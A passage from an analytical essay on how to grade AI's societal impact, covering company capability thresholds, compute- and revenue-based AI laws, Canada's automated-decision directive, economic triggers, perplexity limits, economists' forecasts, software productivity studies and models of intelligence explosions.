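Anthropic has since applied its research threshold, estimating in August 2026 that progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

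A gap of 0.03 is much smaller than the uncertainty in any measurement of research progress, so the number could not show whether the threshold had been met. On 9 November, Anthropic published an assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The next day, it declared the threshold met on the basis of what it expected from future models. The two statements are compatible because the policy allows Anthropic to act on expected as well as observed progress. Outsiders cannot properly check the decision because Anthropic redacted the forecasts.

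Meeting the threshold does not automatically stop development. Anthropic's plan calls for ambitious security projects, comprehensive logs of its AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and outside review of its risk reports. On 30 November, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. The pause goes beyond the plan, so the written duties for this threshold were a poor guide to what the company would do.

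### What laws measure instead

Legislators have mostly avoided capability levels and chosen quantities that a company can report before anyone tests a model.

| Law | Coverage | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk", normally those above 10^25 training operations | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents |
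| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 training operations, with the heaviest duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
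| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 |

Training compute is easy to count, but it is becoming a worse guide to ability as developers find more efficient methods. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of these models advanced the frontier. California's law would not cover a company that trained only models below 10^26 operations, even if they were the best in the world. The European threshold is ten times lower and would cover more of them.

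Legislators use revenue thresholds to spare small companies the paperwork, but revenue doesn't measure how dangerous a company's models are. A company with large revenue probably has many users, but most of that revenue could come from advertising or cloud storage. A company with $400 million in sales can also build a model as dangerous as one from a company with $600 million.

The European law comes closest to grading societal impact. The European Commission can apply the stricter rules to a model below the compute threshold, based on criteria that include its number of individual and business users. The Act presumes a high market impact once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. This measures diffusion, though 10,000 businesses is a tiny share of the European economy.

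The laws also give legal force to the companies' own levels. California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and its attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices, which are still based on the Preparedness Framework, meet the Californian and European requirements. Although the state can enforce the thresholds, companies still write them and can revise them.

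### Canada's four impact levels

Canada's federal government grades its own automated systems by how long their effects last and whether those effects are reversible. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, applies to systems that make or support administrative decisions, such as whether someone receives a benefit or a visa. Officials consider effects on people's rights, health and economic interests, and on the environment.

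| Level | Likely impact | Duration and reversibility | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | Brief and reversible | The system may decide alone |
| II | Moderate | Short-term and probably reversible | The system may decide alone |
| III | High | Ongoing and difficult to reverse | A person makes the final decision |
| IV | Very high | Perpetual and irreversible | A person makes the final decision |

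This resembles Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's test of practical irreversibility, except that the level determines which safeguards are required. Officials find the level with a questionnaire that produces a score from 0 to 100%, and each level covers a quarter of the range. Good safeguards reduce the score by 15%. A system that scores 55% belongs at Level III, but good safeguards would lower its score to about 47% and move it to Level II, where a person no longer has to make the final decision. Yet a wrongly refused visa may be just as hard to put right as before. The score combines how serious an error would be with how likely the department is to prevent one, but the written definitions of the levels mention only how serious it would be.

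The directive also grades each system separately. Many Level I systems, each with brief and reversible effects, could together change how citizens deal with the state without any official having to record an impact above Level I.

### Triggers tied to profits and jobs

Economic triggers depend on what AI has done, regardless of who built it or what it can do. The Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in a 2020 report, is a promise by an AI company to give away part of any enormous future profits. The thresholds are shares of gross world product, so they rise with the world economy. In the report's illustrative schedule, a company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of gross world product, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% on profits above 10%.

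A company whose profits equalled 2% of world output would owe 1% of its profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, and 20% of its profits above that. The total would be about 0.21% of world output, or roughly a tenth of its profits. Companies might sign because the top brackets seem remote, but the largest technology companies now earn profits close to the lowest threshold, which is $117 billion a year if world output is about $117 trillion.

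The clause depends on one company's profits, which may be a poor measure of how much AI changes society. If competition drove the price of AI close to its cost, AI could transform every industry while no developer earned enough to owe anything. The clause would work best if one company captured most of the gains, which is the outcome that most worried O'Keefe and colleagues.

AI companies have also proposed matching public policy to the size of the disruption. In October 2025, Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's Economic Impact* suggested that, in nearly all scenarios, governments offer grants for training workers. It added aid for displaced workers and possibly taxes on AI use if disruption was moderate, and a national wealth fund with stakes in AI if change was very fast. OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, from April 2026, included safety nets that expand automatically when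 measures of displacement pass preset limits and shrink when conditions improve.

Some American states already use this kind of trigger to extend unemployment benefits. The extension starts once unemployment averages at least 6.5% for three months and is at least a tenth higher than in the same period of either of the previous two years. In the extreme scenario from Korinek and colleagues, unemployment of 11.9% would meet the first condition. In their substantial scenario, unemployment reaches only 4.6%, so workers would get no extra help from this rule even though labour's share of income fell by about four percentage points. A trigger based on labour's share would catch some of the changes in pay or ownership that an unemployment trigger misses, if the law set a single way to measure that share.

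### Limits on AI beyond human ability

In late November 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, but that a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits would thus trigger safeguard requirements, but the statement did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

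The suggested measurement is perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward on 22 November. It describes how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns from a huge body of writing and code. If the model gives probability *p* to each token (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next, then

loss = −average(ln *p*), and perplexity = e^loss

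A lower loss means better prediction. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on a private set of computer code, and that OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Pachocki, quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be. At these losses, GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a 37% chance (e^−0.99), the models at 0.76 gave it 47%, and a model in Pachocki's range would give it about 50%.

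Those changes look small for such different abilities, which is one reason to want a measure this fine. Perplexity also doesn't saturate as quickly as a benchmark, since no model can predict every word of a text it has never seen. It also reflects gains in efficiency that a limit on training compute would miss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who doubted that perplexity was exactly the right metric but thought it much better than compute alone for this reason.

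Comparing companies is harder. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which makes each token easier to predict. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 76, the one that divides it into 100 tokens scores 0.76 per token, while the one that divides it into 130 scores about 0.58 and would appear far past Pachocki's window. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would fix this if every company used the same text, but each currently uses its own private code.

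Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. He objected that loss leaves out much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. It covers only pretraining, not reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and receive rewards for good results. The Rupture Brief illustrates this with Kaplan's figures for GPT-4o and o1, which have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. A company at the limit could keep improving its models through reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous than the pretraining it replaced.

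Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimated how much a cap on perplexity would slow progress. Among reasoning models with downloadable weights, those with the same perplexity improved 52% as fast as the best such models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If that held for the leading companies, the cap would at most halve the speed of progress. It might not hold, because a company that could no longer improve pretraining would put more money into everything else.

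So perplexity seems more useful as one warning sign among several than as the limit itself, and Pachocki proposed combining it with other measurements. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, wants legislation to include speed limits that would prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Unlike a cap on perplexity, these would restrict how fast AI changes rather than how good it can become.

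### Hazards, company size and society

Three imagined cases show how little most of these triggers have to do with societal transformation.

| Case | Laboratory frameworks | Revenue threshold of $500 million | Windfall Clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AI products from dozens of small companies take over 30% of the economy's tasks | Probably not triggered | Not triggered | Not triggered |
| A start-up's model can help an amateur make a biological weapon | Triggered, if the start-up has a framework | Not triggered | Not triggered |
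| One company's chatbot slowly changes what a billion people believe | Possibly triggered at Google DeepMind, which tracks manipulation | Probably triggered, because of the company's size | Triggered only if profits are enormous |

The first case would be by far the largest economic change, yet it would not set off any of the three triggers. This is not a flaw in the laboratory frameworks, because they are meant to prevent catastrophes. A company can secure its own model against theft but can do little about unemployment caused by dozens of its competitors. However, "Critical" in a safety framework does not imply a high level of societal impact, and the absence of a trigger is not evidence that little has changed.

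Thresholds for automated research measure what happens inside a company, but Anthropic includes them because faster AI research could bring every other danger sooner and could upset the balance of power between countries. They are perhaps best understood as forecasts of transformation. Triggers based on unemployment or labour's share of income measure part of the transformation itself, and governments rather than AI companies would have to act on them.

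## Whether more capable AI means a larger effect on society

A threshold for automated research works as a forecast of transformation only if more capable AI has larger effects on society. Anyone who uses a capability scale to judge how much AI matters makes the same assumption. But a very capable system might change little for decades. The best-known argument for that possibility is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

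### Why electricity counts as normal

Narayanan and Kapoor separate stages that people often treat as one. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns those methods into products. People and firms then have to adopt the products, and organisations, laws and habits have to adapt. Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review recent work, gives an example from law. A new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms adopt the tool in large numbers.

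Each stage has its own timescale, and a breakthrough in one does little to speed up the next. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan also gives each stage its own measure. Methods are tracked with benchmarks, innovation with studies of how much a product helps its users, early adoption with surveys, and later adaptation with economic indicators. A capability scale covers only methods.

In early US figures cited in the slides, about 40% of adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan estimates the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which amounts to assuming that AI saves a quarter of the time in those hours. Slow adoption can also hold back the technology, because some systems have to learn from real use. Self-driving cars took decades partly for this reason.

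Narayanan and Kapoor count even electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a "normal" AI could still reach the middle level of Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's scale, or an 8 on Silver's. They disagree with forecasters of rapid transformation about speed and control, expecting the large effects to take decades and people to remain in charge throughout. They call this their median outcome, give no probabilities, and decline to predict what comes after the advanced but controllable AI they describe.

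The historical delays may overstate how long AI will take to affect society, because an AI agent can do some of the reorganizing that people had to do themselves when factories adopted electric motors. For example, it can rewrite a company's software and teach the staff to use it. That could shorten the later stages considerably, although somebody with authority still has to let the agent do it. The delays are also a weaker guide to effects that don't require many users, such as the early shifts in power that concern Kokotajlo.

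### Most tasks and all tasks

Arjun Ramani and Zhengdong Wang argue in The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* (2023) that bottlenecks would limit AI's effects even if everyone adopted it at once. They imagine an economy that produces only opinion articles and buildings. If AI makes writing a hundred times faster but does nothing for construction, the economy may only double, because articles can't substitute for buildings. Korinek and colleagues' weak-links formula gives almost the same result if each activity initially accounts for half of spending.

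Research has bottlenecks too. If a scientist has to summarise earlier papers and then pipette fluids into test tubes, AI that summarises instantly doesn't speed up the pipetting, so the next paper arrives only a little sooner. Other bottlenecks are legal or political. London Underground drivers earn nearly twice the national median, although the technology to at least partly replace them has existed for decades.

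Some of Ramani and Wang's technical doubts look less convincing now, such as their suggestion that training models with ten times more computing power might not be practical. The bottleneck argument depends on whether AI leaves any essential task undone, not on those doubts.

For the same reason, the possible effects become very large once AI can do nearly everything. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) cites an upper limit calculated by the economist Charles Jones. If AI fully automates tasks that make up a share *s* of spending, output can grow by a factor of at most 1 / (1 − *s*). This assumes that the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, as Korinek and colleagues do, and that the supply of everything else stays fixed.

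| Share of spending on tasks that AI fully automates | Highest possible output, compared with before |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |
| 100% | No limit from this source |

A seemingly modest improvement in capability, from doing 90% of tasks to doing 99%, raises the ceiling on a system's effect tenfold. A scale that requires a system to do "most" tasks at a given standard could put the 90% and 99% systems at the same level.

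AI that could do all work, including reviewing, managing and building, would also remove many of the obstacles that slowed earlier technologies. If it had robots, it could staff the construction sites and laboratories that hold back the rest of the economy. Ramani and Wang point out that housing, energy, transport and healthcare, which involve a lot of physical work and regulation, account for over a third of American GDP. If AI automated everything outside those sectors and nothing inside them, output could rise to at most a little under three times its present level. Workers who moved into those sectors could raise that limit, but shortages of land, energy or permits could keep output well below it.

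### What economists expect from rapid progress

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked people for separate forecasts of AI's abilities and of the economy. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy organisations), 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026, and respondents took eight hours on average to complete it. Only about 3% of the experts contacted did so. The economists who completed it were younger and more often European than those invited, but reweighting their answers by experience and region made little difference to the results.

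Respondents gave probabilities for three descriptions of AI in 2030. An ability counted only if AI could do the task as cheaply and reliably as a person.

| Scenario | Examples of what AI can do in 2030 | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day, and unloading dishwashers in some homes | 39% |
| Moderate | Almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and driving anywhere people can | 47% |
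| Rapid | Better work than any freelance software engineer, years of research in months or days, and help in any home or factory | 14% |

The instructions warned that regulation, social norms or technical difficulties could delay the use of such systems. Respondents then made an overall forecast for the American economy and separate forecasts assuming each of the three scenarios. The table gives the median for each group, with the overall forecast before the slash and the forecast for rapid progress after it. Growth is the annual average for 2025–2029 or 2045–2049. Participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, which was 62.6% at the start of 2025.

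| Group | Growth, to 2030 | Growth, to 2050 | Participation, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% / 3.3% | 2.5% / 3.5% | 61.0% / 59.1% | 58.3% / 55.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% / 3.7% | 3.0% / 5.3% | 61.1% / 60.0% | 60.0% / 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% / 3.7% | 2.5% / 4.0% | 62.0% / 59.0% | 58.2% / 54.6% |
| General public | 2.4% / 3.5% | 2.8% / 4.5% | 62.0% / 60.6% | 60.0% / 57.7% |

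Economists gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid progress but expected growth of 2.5%, close to the recent average. Their median forecast under rapid progress is also below the 5.4% growth that Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario reaches in its final year. Still, growth at the rapid-progress rates would make the economy about 25% larger in 2050 than growth at 2.5% would.

The expected loss of work is easier to notice. Economists forecast labor force participation of 59.2% in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 55.0% if it is rapid. The gap of 4.2 percentage points equals about 11 million of today's adults, which Karger and colleagues round to 10 million.

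Economists were also very unsure. In the rapid scenario, their median 80% interval for growth around 2050 ran from 1.0%, at which an economy doubles in about 70 years, to 7.0%, at which it doubles in about ten. AI experts gave a higher range, from 2.3% to 9.3%. At their median of 5.3%, the economy would double in about 13 years, compared with about 20 at the economists' 3.5%.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, economists attributed their modest forecasts mainly to slow and uneven diffusion, an ageing population, political conflict, and shortages of energy, chips and data centres. Respondents with the highest growth forecasts for 2030 tended to expect AI to produce major scientific breakthroughs that would outweigh those obstacles.

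Slow diffusion is a good reason to expect little extra growth by 2030. It is a weaker reason to expect little by 2050, when firms would have had twenty years to use machines that already outperformed people at most tasks. Yet the economists' median growth forecast for the rapid scenario rises only from 3.3% to 3.5% over that time. Some may have expected other bottlenecks to persist, which would be reasonable, since machines in the scenario outperform people at most tasks but not all. Others may have stayed too close to the historical figures that the survey displayed prominently, a possibility Karger and colleagues acknowledge.

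No group's median came near the 30% growth that Davidson discusses. Karger and colleagues also cite a review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at roughly 50% if developers build AI that can broadly substitute for human labour. This condition is stricter than the rapid scenario, so the two forecasts conflict less than they appear to.

### Where the forecasters disagree

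Two economists can reach different growth forecasts because they disagree about how capable AI will become or about what capable AI would do to the economy. The researcher Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that the first disagreement was the main one. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting up the variance of the forecasts, a measure of how spread out the possible outcomes are.

They first fitted a probability distribution to each economist's overall forecast and another to the same economist's forecast for rapid progress. Together with the scenario probabilities, these imply a third distribution for slow and moderate progress combined. The total variance is then

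Var(growth) = average variance within the scenarios + variance between the scenarios' averages

The second part is small, as a rough calculation shows. The rapid scenario has a probability of 0.14, and economists expect growth to be about one percentage point higher in it than in the others, so the variance between the scenarios is about 0.14 × 0.86 × 1² ≈ 0.12. The total variance for 2030 is 1.49² ≈ 2.2, so differences between the scenarios account for only about 5% of it.

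Karger and colleagues then divided each part into individual economists' uncertainty and the disagreement between economists. The shares for growth to 2030 were as follows.

| | Individual uncertainty | Disagreement between economists |
|---|---|---|
| Within a scenario | 78.7% | 16.1% |
| Between scenarios | 4.9% | 0.3% |

Most of the spread comes from economists' uncertainty about their own forecasts. About 98% of the disagreement between economists is about what would happen within a given scenario (16.1 / 16.4). The result is similar for 2050, except that disagreement within scenarios about participation rises to nearly 40% of the total spread.

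This is decent evidence against Cunningham's view, at least for these economists, but the exact split depends on the scenarios. Each scenario combines robots with office work, so two people who imagine different robots may appear to disagree about economics. Combining slow and moderate progress also hides some disagreement about AI. The researchers dropped between 11% and 21% of the economists' fitted distributions, depending on the question, because they were inconsistent. Most importantly, the calculation describes the economists' beliefs, which could be wrong. If rapid progress actually added ten percentage points to growth, the variance between the scenarios would be a hundred times larger, and the pace of progress would matter far more than these economists think.

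If the economists are right, a scale that grades capability alone is a poor substitute for an impact scale. Learning that AI had reached the rapid level would raise their median growth forecast by about one percentage point, but their interval would still include growth slower than today's. It would also make them less certain, since the standard deviation of growth to 2030 is 1.98 percentage points with rapid progress and 1.36 without it. A higher capability grade therefore widens the range of plausible effects, especially at the top. Grading impact requires separate measures of adoption and of the work that AI still can't do.

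### Doubled output at one software company

Forecasts can't show whether capable AI runs into bottlenecks in practice. Software is a good place to look because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a medium-sized company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a target for engineers to use AI to double their monthly merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a set of proposed code changes that colleagues can review before it joins the main program.

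The company reached the target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of this came from AI, the researchers followed 802 developers and compared the change in each one's output after starting to use AI with the change among colleagues whose use stayed the same in those months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started, then kept rising with use until it was about 1.5 times the earlier level. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once, so this comparison cannot show whether AI caused all, some or none of it.

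The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so the developers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. Output rose by 44% in code projects started since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, too little to distinguish from chance.

Review became the bottleneck because the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. It responded by automating much of the reviewing. The share of pull requests that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%.

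This case offers support for both sides of the argument. A shortage of human reviewers limited the gains from faster coding, as the bottleneck argument predicts, but the company relieved it within months by using more AI. It is unclear whether this lowered quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, but that figure excludes unnoticed defects and code that will be hard to maintain.

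The study gives strong evidence that sustained use of AI raised the number of pull requests at this company. It can't determine the exact size of the effect, because developers chose when and how much to use AI, and the estimates vary with the statistical method. The company put no limit on spending for AI tools. He and colleagues regard their estimates as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average. They have no measure of the extra code's value to customers.

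### More code than finished software

Demirer and colleagues followed software production further, from writing code to publishing it. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, and three generations of AI tools. The first generation, autocomplete, suggests code as a person types. The second consists of agents that write and edit code under a developer's supervision, and the third of agents that complete whole tasks alone. They matched each new user of these tools with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the same year might have been using AI privately.

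The figures below compare output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption with what it would have been without the tools. The last column adds up the effects estimated for each generation.

| Measure of output | Autocomplete alone | All three generations |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 3.3 times | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 1.5 times | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 1.4 times | 2.8 times |
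| Pull requests | 1.1 times | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.1 times | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a chain of weak links. At each stage, developers combine the output of the previous stage with their own effort, such as checking and planning. If the previous stage produces *G* times as much as before, the next produces

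[θ*G*^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

times as much. Here θ measures how heavily a stage depends on the previous one, and σ measures how easily extra output from the previous stage can replace human effort. The autocomplete results fit best with θ at 0.75 and σ at 0.25, which means that extra code is a very poor replacement for effort later in the chain.

Applying the formula five times, to get from code to releases, predicts that autocomplete's 3.3-fold increase in code leads to about 9.1% more releases, close to the measured 10%. An infinite supply of code would raise releases by only about 9.5%, so on this model autocomplete would have had almost no further effect on finished software, however capable it became.

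Agents exceeded that limit because they also help with later stages. Those working under supervision raised releases by about 20%. An improvement at a late stage has fewer bottlenecks after it, so a modest tool for testing or approving software could have a larger effect than an excellent one for writing it. A capability score that averages the two kinds of ability would not show this difference.

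People may not use the extra software either. Apple's App Store gained 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any marketplace where it could be measured. On Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%. Many of the new apps may be poor, but good ones also compete for limited attention, and automating every stage of production wouldn't give people more time to use apps.

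The decline from code to releases is unlikely to be peculiar to one workplace, because the sample is large and the study compares several stages. The size of each effect is less certain, because people may adopt a tool just as they begin a busy period. To check, the researchers applied the same method to Docker, a programming tool without AI, and found a lasting 23% rise in commits. Some of that rise may be a real benefit of Docker, but it suggests that the AI estimates could be somewhat too high. The study also covers only public code, so it misses software that companies build for their own use. Its count of releases gives a minor update the same weight as a major product.

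### Better models or more practice

The two studies give conflicting evidence on whether more capable models raised output. Demirer and colleagues looked separately at developers who adopted Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, within three weeks of its launch. The agent's effect on their commits fell and then steadied during most of 2025, but rose sharply after Anthropic released a better model, Claude Opus 4.5, in November. Early users of autocomplete, whose model did not change during the period studied, showed no such rise. The researchers conclude that better models mattered more than practice, although they had data for only a short period after the November release.

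He and colleagues found that developers' output grew with their accumulated use of AI. But after each of three major model releases, including Opus 4.5, the output of AI users grew no more than that of non-users over the same months. This comparison is weak because only 36 developers were still working without AI after the last release, and it would miss any benefit that reached the whole company at once, such as better automated reviews. Practice with AI may not have caused all the growth in output, since more productive developers may use AI more.

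If better models drive the gains, output should rise fairly soon after models move up a capability scale, at least in the early stages of production. If practice drives them, one model's effect could keep growing for years after its release while its capability grade stayed the same.

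## Whether the levels arrive in order and with warning

An ordered scale helps a government prepare only if AI reaches the lower levels first and stays at each one long enough for the government to act. Suppose a legislature starts work when AI reaches a level, and needs three years to draft a law, pass it and hire people to enforce it. A level that lasts ten years leaves plenty of time. If AI advances ten times as fast, the same level lasts one year, and the law takes effect two years after AI has reached the next level.

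### Farming, steam and the atomic bomb

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone don't claim AI must pass through their three levels in turn. In their reading of history, plant domestication and steam power each grew into a much wider revolution, but nuclear weapons did not lead, at least directly, to technologies with broader effects, so a technology can reach a low level and stay there. They also think a sudden advance could bring radical change without smaller effects to warn of it, and they recommend preparing for several routes to the top level.

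None of their examples shows a technology skipping levels. The closest case may be the atomic bomb. It was first tested less than seven years after the discovery of nuclear fission, and fission had almost no effect on society in between. Anyone watching only for social effects would have had no warning, but physicists saw the danger within months by working out what fission could do. This is a reason to read a capability scale alongside an impact scale, even if capability predicts impact poorly.

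Levels can arrive in order only if they describe effects that have happened, so the question of order also makes little sense for a scale that grades potential. If steam power always had the potential to start the Industrial Revolution, it belonged at the top level in 1712, when its main use was pumping water out of mines. The grade people gave it could rise later only because they had learned more about its potential.

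### From level 9 to level 10

Mowshowitz thinks the top two levels of Silver's scale would arrive almost together. In 2024 he expected AI to reach about 8.5 even if the models hardly improved. Any substantial advance beyond that would take it to 9, and AI at that level would probably be superintelligent or able to help build a superintelligence, which would take it to 10. He finds it hard to imagine AI stopping at 9.

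Past inventions don't support Mowshowitz's argument. Agriculture and the printing press have long been at level 9 without becoming a 10. But a printing press can't design a better printing press, and his argument depends on AI being able to design better AI. Silver's definition of level 9 doesn't require that ability, so AI could reach level 9 by ending most infectious disease, or by making a new kind of weapon possible, and still be poor at AI research.

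Silver's grading method may also make the two levels look closer together than they are. He put nuclear weapons at 9 because of their expected effect. Each level on his scale represents ten times the effect of the one below, so an AI with a 10% chance of reaching level 10 already has the expected effect of a 9 (0.1 × 10^10 = 10^9). AI could therefore be graded 9 solely because it might reach 10, even with a 90% chance that it never does. Mowshowitz's claim is more informative if level 9 means effects that AI has already had.

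*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence from the leading companies on how close AI is to building its own successor. At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Still, GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. Chan and colleagues conclude that the productivity gains are not yet large enough for AI progress to accelerate by itself, though newer systems are probably approaching that point.

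People read such figures differently. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a security research centre at Georgetown University, describes some observers who see the beginning of a feedback loop and others who compare AI tools with modern programming languages or spreadsheets. The 80% figure fits either view. Compilers already write nearly all machine code, and nobody thinks they are building their successors. The rise in work done without close supervision is harder to dismiss as ordinary tooling, but people, or AI under closer supervision, still did about three quarters of the work. Mowshowitz's premise therefore looks plausible for AI a few years from now, but it doesn't follow from a level 9 rating.

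### Two very different results for faster research

Even if AI takes over most research, faster innovation would add very little to the economy by 2030, according to Korinek and colleagues. In their model, research receives a share of GDP that doesn't depend on AI, so AI helps research only by making the economy larger. In the extreme scenario, the research budget is 32% larger than it would be without AI. A permanent increase of that size would eventually raise the stock of ideas by about 10%, but this would take decades, and by 2030 the stock is only 0.6% larger.

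Korinek and colleagues call their estimates of this effect "likely a lower bound". In their model, new ideas make workers more productive but don't improve AI. They set AI's progress by hand in each scenario, so any self-improvement is already included in that assumed progress and can't speed it up further.

Korinek and three co-authors model the missing feedback in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026). They show that growth becomes explosive if technological and economic feedback together outweigh diminishing returns to research. "Explosive" here means that the growth rate keeps rising, whereas Davidson's earlier threshold was a fixed rate of 30% a year.

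Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out a simple version with one kind of research. Let *A* be how efficiently AI uses computing power and *C* the amount of computing power available, so that AI supplies *C* × *A* units of research labour. Then

d*A*/d*t* = δ(*CA*)^λ · *A*^(1−β) = δ*C*^λ · *A*^(1+λ−β)

where δ is the productivity of each researcher. The value of λ, which is at most 1, is lower when researchers duplicate one another's work. The value of β is higher when good ideas become harder to find more quickly. If *C* stays fixed, growth accelerates when λ is greater than β. With λ at 0.8 and β at 0.5, each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by 23% (2^0.3 ≈ 1.23). With β at 1, each doubling lowers it by 13%, and progress gradually slows.

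Economic feedback could still make growth accelerate in the second case. Suppose better AI earns enough money that each 1% gain in efficiency pays for 0.3% more computing power. The combined feedback is then 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04, just above β, so growth accelerates. Davidson and colleagues model several research sectors, so better software can also speed up chip research, for example. In a simple simulation fitted to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research elsewhere produced a singularity within six years.

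A singularity in this sense is a date at which the equations give an infinite value. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects that to happen. The usual interpretation is that growth would be extremely fast for a while before something outside the model stopped it.

The two papers conflict less than their figures of 0.6% and infinity suggest. Korinek and colleagues leave out the feedback and stop at 2030. Davidson and colleagues assume that software research is fully automated, which hasn't happened, and no one knows whether the real economy would meet their condition if it did. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists estimating such a condition, with economic feedback included, as future work.

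### What could slow the loop

Chan and colleagues review the evidence on the main things that might prevent runaway progress in software.

| Possible brake | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Ideas get harder to find | Estimates from three areas of AI research suggest that growth in AI labour could outweigh this |
| Experiments need computing power | This could prevent runaway progress if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but it is unclear whether they do |
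| Training data runs short | Internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current pace after 2028; AI can generate its own practice material in mathematics and coding more easily than in biology |
| Some tasks resist automation | In theory, fast enough automation elsewhere could compensate, but nobody has good data on which tasks will remain |
| Training takes time | Runs can last three months or more, and improving an existing model avoids only some of the delay |

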